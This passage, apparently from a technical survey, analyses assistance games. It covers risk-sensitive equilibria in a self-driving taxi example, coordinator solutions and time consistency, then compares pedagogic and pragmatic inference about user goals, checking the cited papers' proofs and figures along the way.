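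CVaR changes more gradually. It can also be interpreted as a worst case over probabilities, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains for a wide class of risk measures. CVaR over the worst 20% equals the worst expected value that can result from changing the probabilities, as long as none rises to more than five times its true value. Here the averse share rises from 10% to 50%, so the taxi behaves exactly like a risk-neutral taxi that believes half its passengers are averse. An observer who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether the manufacturer was cautious or had bad data.

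### The coordinator

One way to look for an equilibrium is to fix the user's strategy, find the machine's best response, then find the user's best response to that, and repeat until neither strategy changes. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call this the person-by-person approach. It can stop at a pair of strategies that is not the best pair, even though neither player can improve it alone, as with the convention in which nine passengers in ten have to press the button.

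They instead imagine a *coordinator* who sees only what all the players see. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, which is a rule for turning private information into an action. Their example has two controllers who share one signal and each have a private one. All signals and actions are binary. A controller's strategy must name an action for each of four combinations of signals, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. Once the coordinator has seen the shared signal, a prescription only has to cover the two values of a private signal, so each controller has four possible prescriptions. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all. This smaller search still finds the best pair of strategies, because every pair corresponds to a rule for the coordinator and vice versa.

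Over several periods, the method works as follows:

1. The coordinator forms a belief about everything that is hidden, using the public history.
2. It gives each player a prescription for the current period.
3. The players apply their prescriptions to what they privately know, and act.
4. The coordinator sees the new public information and updates its belief, knowing which prescriptions produced it.

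This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which one agent acts on a belief about a hidden state. It can be solved by working backwards from the last period, finding the best prescriptions for every possible belief in each period.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the method to assistance games, where it simplifies further because θ is the only private information. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of types. They also proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief.

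In the fork, the coordinator chooses one of two defaults and, for each of two passenger types, one of two actions (override or stay silent), so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans to compare. With 70% tolerant passengers, an override cost of 1 and a risk-neutral machine, the best plan is the familiar RISKY default that only averse passengers override. Its average score is 36.1, and the next best plan scores 36.5. The number of prescriptions, which assign an action to each type, rises quickly in larger games. In the full taxi game, the passenger has six possible actions in each period (silence, four directions and "stop"), so three types give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 prescriptions.

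Nayyar and colleagues state all their results for expected total cost. Capponi and colleagues keep the coordinator but have it minimise ρ<sup>M</sup>(ρ<sup>U</sup><sub>θ</sub>(C)) instead.

### Is every coordinator solution an equilibrium?

Their main theorem is that any solution to the coordinator's problem is a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule because the coordinator updates them that way. The machine can't do better by changing its strategy, because it has the same objective as the coordinator, who has already minimized it. The user can't do better either. If some type could lower her own score with a different strategy, the coordinator could prescribe that strategy to her. The other types' scores would stay the same, so by monotonicity the coordinator's objective would fall, which is impossible because it was already at its minimum.

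(This argument has to keep the machine's response to each public history fixed. If it kept the response to each *belief* fixed, a new prescription would change how the machine interprets the user's actions, and that could affect the other types.)

The last step of the proof has a gap because it requires the machine's objective to fall when one type's score falls, and monotonicity guarantees only that the objective doesn't rise. The step needs *strict monotonicity*, which means that the objective falls whenever one type's score falls and no other type's rises. An expectation over types is strictly monotone if every type has positive probability, but the worst case over types is not.

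The fork provides a counterexample. The worst-case taxi defaults to SAFE when an override adds 1 to the passenger's score, where lower scores are better. An averse passenger stays silent and scores 40. A tolerant passenger scores 35 if she overrides and 36 if she stays silent. The worst score is 40 either way, so "everyone stays silent" also solves the coordinator's problem. But it isn't an equilibrium, because a tolerant passenger improves her score by 1 if she overrides.

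The same flaw occurs in planning problems with only one decision-maker. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, describe a planner who will reach either a cheap branch or an expensive one, with equal probability, and must then buy between 1 and 2 units of a good. A unit costs 1 on the cheap branch and 4 on the expensive one. The lowest possible worst-case cost is 4, and it stays at 4 even if the planner wastefully buys 2 units on the cheap branch. They show that CVaR isn't strictly monotone either, except when the fraction is 100%, where CVaR equals the expected cost. Value at risk has the same problem, since it ignores what happens to the users outside the chosen share.

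The theorem is easy to repair. If the machine is monotone and each type has a best response, at least one solution is an equilibrium. To find one, we can start from any solution and replace each type's prescription with her best response to the machine's strategy. No type's score rises, so the machine's score doesn't rise either. That score was already at its minimum, so the new pair is also a solution. Every type is now doing the best she can, so this solution is an equilibrium.

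The coordinator can find such a solution by breaking ties in favour of the lowest average score. With nine tolerant passengers in ten, the average is 35.5 if the tolerant ones override and 36.4 if they stay silent, so the tie-break selects the equilibrium, in which they override. Grand-Clément proves a similar result for a planner with several objectives. A plan that is best for the worst-off objective may still be wasteful, but if it has the highest sum of objectives among all such plans, no objective can improve without another getting worse.

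Researchers in robust optimisation, who plan for the worst case over a set of scenarios, use the same idea. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends comparing tied solutions by how they perform in the other scenarios. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends this to two-stage problems, where a second decision follows once the uncertain facts are known, much as a passenger responds to a default. In its numerical example on where to build facilities, the refined solutions did significantly better outside the worst case.

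### Which risk measures satisfy the assumptions?

Capponi and colleagues require both players to have *convex risk measures*. These have to be monotone and to meet two further conditions:

- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain cost of *a* raises the score by exactly *a*.
- *Convexity*: a blend of two uncertain costs never scores worse than the same blend of their two scores, so diversification doesn't add risk.

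Several of the measures they discuss fail one of these conditions. Value at risk, for example, is not convex. Because it doubles when all costs double, convexity would mean that the score of a sum never exceeds the sum of the scores. Han, Wang and Wu (2023) note in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* that value at risk lacks this property.

The paper also classes expected disutility, E[g(C)] with g convex and non-decreasing, as a convex risk measure, but it generally lacks the translation invariance that such a measure requires. If g squares positive costs, a guaranteed cost of 2 scores 4 and a guaranteed cost of 3 scores 9, so adding 1 to the cost raises the score by 5. For guaranteed costs, translation invariance requires g(z + a) = g(z) + a, so g must be a straight line with slope 1, and the only expected disutility that meets this requirement is risk-neutral.

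The theorem still holds because it doesn't use translation invariance. The mistake matters more for the strategies, which depend only on the current state and the machine's belief. With squared costs, a user who has incurred no cost so far prefers a certain cost of 5 (expected squared cost 25) to an even chance of 0 or 8 (expected squared cost 32). If she has already incurred a cost of 10, she prefers the gamble, because its expected squared total is 212, compared with 225 for the certain cost. The state must therefore include her accumulated cost so that the machine can act on her preferences.

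Mean-variance is translation-invariant and convex but not monotone, as the example of the two robot controllers showed. It can violate monotonicity by a large margin. At θ = 0.05, a certain cost of 100 scores 100, while an even chance of 0 or 100 scores 50 + 0.05 × 2,500 = 175, although it never costs more than 100.

The theorem still holds if only the user has a mean-variance measure. The paper's proof cites the monotonicity of both players' measures but uses only the machine's, because it starts from the user's scores and doesn't depend on how she arrived at them.

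A machine with a mean-variance measure over *types* can prefer that some passengers not do what is best for them. Suppose that half the passengers are tolerant, the default is SAFE, an override costs 1, and the machine adds the variance of the scores to their mean. If tolerant passengers override, the scores are 35 and 40, and the machine's total is 37.5 + 6.25 = 43.75. If they stay silent, the scores are 36 and 40, and the total is 38 + 4 = 42. The machine prefers silence because the more equal scores give a lower total, although silence helps nobody. Under a RISKY default, where each type does what is best for her, the total is 49.75. So no coordinator solution has every type doing what is best for her, however ties are broken. The theorem excludes such a machine by requiring ρ<sup>M</sup> to be monotone, but a designer who wants "consistent service across users" could easily choose this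 objective.

Some monotone alternatives also add a penalty to the mean, and Han and colleagues work out which penalties qualify. Roughly, the penalty must not grow faster than the gap between the mean and the worst outcome. One example is λ times the difference between CVaR and the mean, with λ between 0 and 1. The machine still has to learn only one number, λ. With CVaR over the worst 40% of days, RISKY scores 30 + 15λ and SAFE scores 35 + 7.5λ, so a passenger prefers SAFE if her λ is above 2/3.

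Another alternative is the *entropic risk measure*,

$$\rho_\gamma(C) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma C}\right],$$

where a higher γ > 0 means more aversion to risk. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that it is a convex risk measure. Monotonicity and translation invariance follow directly from the properties of the logarithm and the exponential. Doubling all costs doesn't simply double the score, however, so γ depends on the unit of cost just as θ does.

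For small γ, the entropic score is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance, so γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.1 correspond roughly to the tolerant and averse passengers. With the cost distributions used for the fork, the tolerant passenger still prefers RISKY, which scores 34.8 against 36.1 for SAFE, and the averse passenger still prefers SAFE, which scores 41.7 against 54.2 for RISKY. With γ = 0.1, the coin toss for 0 or 100 scores about 93, which is correctly below its worst outcome of 100.

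The entropic measure is also strictly monotone. A machine that applies it to types doesn't need the tie-break.

### Plans that the user will not carry out

Suppose a trip has an even chance of costing 10. Otherwise, the passenger chooses between paying 4 and paying 6. She uses a mean-variance risk measure with θ = 0.5 and plans her choice in advance.

If she plans to pay 4, the total will be 10 or 4, with a mean of 7 and a variance of 9, for a score of 11.5. If she plans to pay 6, the total will be 10 or 6, with a mean of 8 and a variance of 4, for a score of 10. The lower score is better, so she plans to pay 6. When she reaches the choice, however, no uncertainty remains, so she compares 4 with 6 and pays 4.

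Her risk measure is *time-inconsistent*, meaning the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) traces time consistency to Bellman's principle of optimality, which the usual method of working backwards relies on.

This causes two difficulties for the model. First, the equilibrium inequalities compare complete strategies as the players judge them at the start, so "pay 6" can be part of an equilibrium even though no passenger would do it. Second, the machine may draw a false conclusion about θ. Judged in advance, paying 6 is better if 8 + 4θ is less than 7 + 9θ, which means θ > 0.2. If the machine assumes that passengers carry out their advance plans and sees this one pay 4, it will conclude that her θ is at most 0.2. But every type pays 4 at that point, so the observation contains no information about her.

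One response is to consider only plans that the user will carry out, which economists call consistent planning. Here she would plan to pay 4 and accept a score of 11.5. *Variance strikes back* (2025) studies equilibria with this kind of requirement in time-inconsistent games with any number of players. The corresponding refinement of Capponi and colleagues' equilibrium is *subgame perfection*, which would require both players' strategies to remain best responses from every later period onwards. Capponi and colleagues leave this refinement to future work.

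Using a monotone measure doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a user judges costs by CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. There is an even chance that her cost is 0, and otherwise she must choose between a certain cost of 7 and a gamble with even chances of 0 and 12. In advance, the certain cost scores 7 and the gamble scores 6, because the worst half of all outcomes averages the one-in-four chance of 12 with an equal chance of 0. She therefore prefers the gamble in advance. When she reaches the choice, however, the worst half of the gamble is 12, so she takes the certain 7.

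Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, define time consistency by the condition that today's score of an uncertain cost equals today's score of tomorrow's score. The entropic measure satisfies this because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. If ρ<sub>γ</sub>(C | news) is tomorrow's score, then

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma\,\rho_\gamma(C \mid \text{news})}\right] = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\gamma C} \mid \text{news}\right]\right] = \rho_\gamma(C).$$

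This works only if γ stays the same over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that the entropic measure is essentially the only convex risk measure that is time-consistent, depends only on the probability distribution of the final cost, and always gives a positive score to a possible loss. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that this holds even with two periods. The entropic family includes its limits, the expected cost as γ goes to zero and the worst case as γ goes to infinity.

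The alternative is to give up the second condition and let the score depend on when the user learns things. One applies a risk measure to the last step, adds the result to the costs of the step before, applies the measure again, and so on back to the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses nested measures like this for machines that learn from experience.

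Nested measures are consistent but can be hard to interpret. Suppose a user has a one-in-four chance of paying 12, and CVaR is applied over the worst half of outcomes at each step. If she learns the result all at once, the score is 6. If she first learns whether there is any danger (an even chance) and then, if there is, whether she pays (another even chance), the score is 12, even though the probabilities of the final costs are the same. Some passengers may dislike getting bad news in stages, but a designer who chose nested CVaR for its mathematical convenience would be attributing this dislike to all of them.

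*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) instead starts from a given plan that no other plan uniformly beats, and constructs risk measures for the later stages under which the user would carry it out.

The machine can be time-inconsistent too, because its belief changes as it learns. Suppose there are four equally common types of passenger and the machine minimises the average loss of the worst-served half. Two types override at the first junction and then lose nothing more. For the other two, the machine must choose between a road on which each loses 7 and a road on which one loses nothing and the other loses 12. With these numbers, taken from the CVaR example, the machine plans to take the second road but prefers the first once it knows that the passenger is one of these two types. A passenger who relied on the announced plan at the first junction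 may then regret her choice.

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) studies this problem for games in which players apply such measures to one another's types. For risk-neutral players, an equilibrium calculated before anyone learns her type is also an equilibrium afterwards. Liu points out that this can fail when players are averse to risk. Of the coherent measures in that paper (convex ones that double when all costs double), only expectation and the worst case are time-consistent without a special construction. Liu therefore lets players revise their risk measures when they learn their types, based on their original measures and the strategies they expected. If a set of strategies is an equilibrium under the revisions it produces, it was also an equilibrium before players learned their types. The converse requires a further condition on the game.

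The machine's inequality uses only the prior, so the model in effect assumes that the machine commits to its strategy at the start. A manufacturer can program a taxi to keep to its plan but can't do the same for the passenger, so her inconsistency is harder to deal with than the taxi's.

Time consistency also affects how easy the game is to solve. The coordinator works backwards, which requires splitting the objective into the current cost and a score for everything that follows. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that many common risk measures can't be split this way. One example is the variance of journey time when one traffic jam makes the next more likely. With such measures, the coordinator needs more information than the current state and belief.

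Grand-Clément shows that the difficulty of risk-averse planning depends on the risk measure. One can rewrite the planning problem as a game against an imaginary opponent who alters the probabilities. For CVaR of the total cost, the opponent has a single budget for these changes across all periods, which links the periods and typically makes the problem hard. For the entropic measure, the opponent incurs a penalty that splits into a separate amount for each period. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), which studies games on networks where each player has her own risk measure, also uses the entropic measure for the first class of problems it analyses.

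### The taxi simulation

Capponi and colleagues tested their model on a small road network with three possible destinations. The passenger's θ is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2. They compared three strategies:

- *Machine-neutral*: the taxi ignores risk and acts as if θ were 0.
- *Machine-average*: the taxi knows the prior and chooses the best journey for the average θ, but the passenger never intervenes.
- *Human-machine*: the taxi and the passenger follow the coordinator's solution, in which she can override the taxi and it learns from this.

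Each strategy's regret is measured against a benchmark in which the passenger tells the taxi her θ in the first period. In each of three graphs, the prior probability of one type varies, and the remaining probability is divided equally between the other two.

The human-machine strategy always had the lowest regret and the machine-neutral strategy the highest. Ignoring risk did little harm when the passenger was almost certainly the 0.01 type, but more harm as the 0.2 type became more likely. The machine-average strategy approached the benchmark when the taxi was nearly certain of the type. It also did better when the 0.01 type was almost ruled out than when all three types were equally likely. With the 0.01 type almost ruled out, the taxi plans for θ = 0.15, which is fairly close to both remaining types. When all three are equally likely, it plans for about 0.103, which is far from both 0.01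 and 0.2.

The authors report these results only as graphs, but the same comparison for the fork, with an override cost of 1, gives an idea of the sizes:

| Share of tolerant passengers | Taxi ignores risk | Best road without overrides | Best default with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Overrides help most when around 80% of passengers are tolerant, because the taxi's best guess is then likely to lead to a large loss. When 10% are tolerant, overrides hardly matter, because SAFE is right for nearly everyone and the few tolerant passengers lose only 2.

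The human-machine strategy could not have done worse in this comparison, because the coordinator chooses the best of all pairs of strategies, including those in which the passenger never speaks. The simulation therefore shows only the size of the benefit, and only for one small network with three types. Variance causes no trouble in the route-planning example because the taxi always goes where it is told and the costs of different roads are independent, unlike in real traffic, so the variances add up along a route.

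The regret also averages over types according to the prior, so the simulated machine is neutral towards user risk. The numerical study does not test the other half of the model, in which the machine is averse to serving some passengers badly. It also has no human subjects, only simulated passengers who know the taxi's prior, track its belief exactly and override the taxi whenever they calculate that they should.

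## Should the user act naturally or act so as to teach the machine?

A frequent passenger has a reason to override the taxi even when doing so would not be worthwhile on a single trip, because the taxi will remember it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) found a similar incentive in apprenticeship, where a person performs a task while a machine watches and the machine then works alone. Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that she performs the task as well as she can, as if nobody were watching. They proved that this is not always her best choice, even if the machine expects her to do so.

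In the proof's example, the user makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

A user who ignores the machine makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. Suppose the machine assumes she behaves this way. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

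Now let θ be 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and the machine's 90 staples are worth another 45.9. One of each is worth only 1, but the machine's 50 of each are then worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the machine's. In general, making one of each is better than making two staples if

$$1 + 50 > 92(1-\theta),$$

which means θ > 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips if θ < 51/92. So she should make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

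The average benefit is small. About 11% of types change what they make, and the expected total over all types rises from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem proves that a user can have a reason to teach, but her gain depends on the task.

### Demonstrations in a grid world

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each run, the user steers a robot from the middle of a grid while the machine watches. The machine then steers the robot from a random square. The reward at each square depends on how close it is to certain landmarks, and only the user knows how much each landmark matters. The machine estimates these weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats the user as an expert who makes some random errors.

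An *expert* demonstration simply collects as much reward as it can. In the paper's illustration, it goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the machine learns where the best area is and little else. An *instructive* demonstration is a path τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ<sub>θ</sub> is the average record the machine would expect from a user with weights θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the machine, and η sets the size of the penalty. In the illustration, this demonstration visits both high-reward areas.

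The experiment used 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 landmarks. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the machine's regret, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour predicted from those estimates and the behaviour the true rewards would produce. All three improvements were highly significant (F > 962 for each). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10. The machine learned in the same way from both kinds of demonstration, so the improvement came entirely from the demonstrations the user gave. But this user was a program with the machine's learning method built into it.

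A follow-up varied how competent the machine expected the user to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A machine that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, she can't show it which set of weights is hers, because many sets lead to the same perfect path.

### A ladder of reasoning

If the user adapts to the machine, the machine can take this into account when it interprets her. Researchers describe this as a ladder:

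1. A user *acts alone* if she does what is best for the task without considering what the machine will learn.
2. A *literal* machine infers her goal by assuming that she acts alone.
3. A *pedagogic* user chooses her actions by predicting what a literal machine will infer and do.
4. A *pragmatic* machine infers her goal by assuming that she is pedagogic.

The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the example of a friend who says "I ate some of the pizza". This would be literally true even if the friend had eaten all of it, but a listener concludes that some is left, because a friend who wanted to be informative would have said "all" if none were left.

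The ladder could go on forever. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, instead look for a point where another step would change nothing. Their user is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she takes action a is proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(s,\,b,\,a;\,\theta)},$$

where s is the state, b is the machine's belief and Q is the total reward she can expect after taking the action. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Q includes the benefit of a better-informed machine, so she teaches whenever it helps with the task. The machine uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Since Q depends on how the belief will change, and the change depends on Q, the two have to be solved together, working backwards from the end of the task.

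In one example, a user in a kitchen wants soup, but the machine initially believes that she wants salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. At her second turn, she waits. The literal machine here assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so her waiting is compatible with salad, because the machine could chop the spinach itself. A pragmatic machine reasons that a user who wanted salad would have added spinach to remove any doubt, so it infers soup. The user acts the same way with both machines, but only the pragmatic one finishes the soup.

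With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the success rates were:

| User's β | User who disregards the machine's inferences, literal machine | Pedagogic user, pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the user makes so many mistakes that the machine can infer little about her goal from her actions. Each machine in this table meets exactly the kind of user it expects, so the table shows the benefit of moving both players up the ladder together. It doesn't show how a pragmatic machine performs when its user isn't teaching. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later solved larger assistance games and found teaching in those solutions too.

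### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal machine can leave the user with no way to get what she wants. In their example, the user and the machine build a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The user adds a block, and then the machine adds the last one. She wants either a square or an L (a column of three with one block beside it). Each new block can go at the SIDE or on TOP. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the shared payoffs are:

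| User's block, machine's block | She wants a square | She wants an L |
|---|---|---|
| SIDE, SIDE | 2 | 0 |
| SIDE, TOP | 0 | 2 |
| TOP, SIDE | 0 | 2 |
| TOP, TOP | −2 | 0 |

If she were building a square alone, her next block would have to go at the SIDE. For an L, she would need one block in each place and could start with either, so a literal machine assumes that she is equally likely to choose each.

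Let b be the machine's prior probability that she wants a square. If she plays SIDE, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{square} \mid \text{SIDE}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If she plays TOP, the belief falls to zero, so 2b/(1+b) is the highest belief in the square that she can produce with one action. That value is for a user who never makes mistakes, and allowing for mistakes would lower it.

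If this belief is p, then after SIDE the machine expects 2p from adding its own block at the SIDE and 2(1 − p) from adding it on TOP. It will complete the square only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the user wants a square. If she plays SIDE, the machine's belief in the square rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on TOP and completes an L. If she plays TOP, the machine is certain that she wants an L, so it puts its block at the SIDE and again completes an L. She can't prevent this, even though the machine reasons correctly from its assumption that users act alone. If they did, two-thirds of those who played SIDE would want an L.

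The general formula is similar. Suppose that k actions are equally good for her actual goal and that m actions, including all of those k, are equally good for the alternative. The ceiling is then

$$\frac{mb}{mb + k(1-b)}.$$

If the same actions are best for both goals, k equals m and the machine learns nothing. The ceiling is higher when the alternative goal allows many more actions, because a user with that goal would be less likely to pick this action by chance.

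### One more round of reasoning

A pedagogic user can see that SIDE is ambiguous because users who want an L sometimes play it. If they always played TOP instead, they would still get their L, and SIDE would clearly signal that the user wants a square. A pragmatic machine that expects users to play this way completes the square after SIDE, however low the prior probability that the user wants one.

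It is less obvious why a user who wants an L would switch to TOP. When b is below 1/3, a literal machine that never errs gives her an L either way, so she has no reason to prefer one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have her plan for a literal machine that sometimes picks the worse action. After TOP, the machine is certain that she wants an L and rarely errs. After SIDE it is less sure and errs more often, so TOP is slightly safer. With b = 0.2 and a literal machine that has β = 1, her expected payoffs are:

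| Goal | She plays SIDE | She plays TOP |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A user who always picks the better action now plays SIDE for a square and TOP for an L. A pragmatic machine can then infer her goal with certainty, so the ceiling no longer applies.

If the user makes mistakes, the result depends on how reliable she imagines the literal machine to be. Suppose her own β is 5. In the case above, SIDE raises the pragmatic machine's belief in the square from 20% to about 71%, enough for the machine to complete the square. If she instead plans for a literal machine with β = 10, the benefit of playing TOP for an L shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.0025. She then picks almost at random, and SIDE raises the belief only to 20.2%. In the paper's analysis, her incentive to signal shrinks exponentially as the imagined machine becomes more reliable.

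The best pair of strategies can also be found without imagining any errors. A square requires the machine to answer SIDE with SIDE, so a user who wants an L has to play TOP, and the machine should then play SIDE again. The machine should therefore play SIDE whatever she does, and her block alone determines the shape. The coordinator introduced earlier would choose this pair because it earns the maximum of 2 for both types of user. The extra round of reasoning lets two separate players reach it without a coordinator.

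Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one extra round is enough in any assistance game that meets two conditions:

- every goal has its own signals, so no action is a pedagogic user's best choice for two different goals;
- signalling involves no sacrifice, so after any of these signals the pair can still earn as much as if the machine had known the goal from the start.

The machine then knows the goal after one action, and the two players go on to earn as much as a fully informed team would. No other pair of strategies can earn more, so this pair is optimal however long the game lasts.

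Many of the earlier examples don't meet these conditions. The office-supplies user has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 she must give up 0.02 to signal. At the fork, an averse passenger facing a RISKY default loses q when she overrides it. More generally, if a game has more goals than available actions, each goal can't have its own signal. The paper leaves the case of shared signals to future work.

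### What if the user is not teaching?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the designer doesn't know whether the user will teach. They prove that the four combinations of user and machine always rank in the same order, from best to worst (ties are possible):

1. pedagogic user, pragmatic machine;
2. pedagogic user, literal machine;
3. user who acts alone, literal machine;
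4. user who acts alone, pragmatic machine.

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic machine is by definition the best response to a pedagogic user, so the first combination is at least as good as the second. A pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal machine as she would by acting alone, or she would have no reason to teach, so the second is at least as good as the third. A literal machine is the best response to a user who acts alone, so the third is at least as good as the fourth. The proof holds for any game in which the players share a payoff.

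The block task with b = 0.2 illustrates the ranking. These are the average payoffs over both types of user:

| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| User acts alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic user | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal machine always ends up with an L, which is what 80% of users want. With the pragmatic machine, everyone who wants a square gets one. But a user who wants an L and acts alone plays SIDE half the time, and the pragmatic machine then gives her a square.

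The ranking doesn't settle which machine to build, because that depends on how many users teach. If a share t of users are pedagogic, the pragmatic machine's average payoff in this example is 1.2 + 0.8t, so it is better when t is above one half. For any b below 1/3, the threshold is

$$t = \frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

With b = 0.05, about 89% of users would have to teach. The rarer the square, the more people want an L and might accidentally ask for a square. When b is above 1/3, both machines always play SIDE, so the choice between them makes no difference.

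A designer who knew t could also build a machine that allowed for both users who teach and users who don't. It would calculate how likely each kind of user was to play SIDE and combine the results by Bayes' rule. In this task, it would switch from the literal response to the pragmatic one at the same threshold.

### The evidence from human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both machines on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented at a conference in 2016. In the experiment, sixty people moved across a grid towards a goal and could step on orange, purple and cyan tiles along the way. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, which makes eight possible combinations. The participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just played for points. The other half also knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a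 different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

People who were showing the task walked over a greater variety of safe colours than people who were just doing it. They also returned to tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. The two groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, in effect a literal machine, and it recovered the rewards better from showing than from doing. So a user's teaching can help even a machine that isn't designed to interpret her actions as teaching.

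Milli and Dragan measured how often each machine's best guess among the eight combinations was right. As their theorem predicts, the pragmatic machine did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal machine did with people who were teaching. But the literal machine also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were teaching, which the theorem does not predict. This difference was not statistically significant, so pragmatic interpretation showed no benefit there, but no clear harm either. In simulations where the user followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic machine did better.

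Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always do so in the way the model assumes. Milli and Dragan fitted both models to each participant. The model of acting alone was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When they simulated a population in which only 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. The pragmatic machine would still have been ahead at 90%, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways.

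The pragmatic machine was no more accurate when it used a mixture of the two models, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model did alone. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. A model can predict actions well by getting right which ones are common overall, even if it is poor at distinguishing the people who take them.

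They give a small example with two goals and three actions, in which the more accurate predictive model is worse at inferring the goals. The probabilities it assigns to the true goals multiply to 1/8, compared with 4/27 for the other model. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, apparently because of a wrong exponent, and that would reverse the comparison.) The example depends on a wrong prior, because the machine treats the goals as equally likely although one is twice as common as the other in the data. With the correct prior, the better predictor in this example is also better at inference. When both models are imperfect, the better predictor can still be worse at inference even if the prior is right.

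### The 2026 reply

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this objection briefly. They argue that a machine with a pragmatic strategy responds more to the user's cues, however accurate its model of her is, and that this gives her more control over the outcome. They add that this reduces the known tendency of literal machines to be overconfident.

The point about control is correct for the block task. With b = 0.2, the literal machine builds an L whatever she does, while the pragmatic one lets her choose. This is a property of the machine's strategy, so it holds even if the machine is wrong about how she thinks. It matters because a machine that can't be steered away from its initial guess is hard to correct.

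But a user can have control and still get a bad result. If she wants an L and plays SIDE, which would be a sensible start if she were working alone, she has in effect asked for a square without knowing it. The reply is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem, because the theorem is about the results users actually get and the reply is about the results they could get if they understood the machine.

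The claim about overconfidence also depends on how the user acts. After SIDE, with b = 0.2, the literal machine gives the square a probability of 1/3, while the pragmatic machine is certain of it. If she acts alone, 1/3 is correct and the pragmatic machine is overconfident. In a similar example from Milli and Dragan, a robot watches someone walk on the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who may use either will often take the pavement anyway, but a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden, because it assumes that someone who wanted to teach it that the grass was allowed would have walked there.

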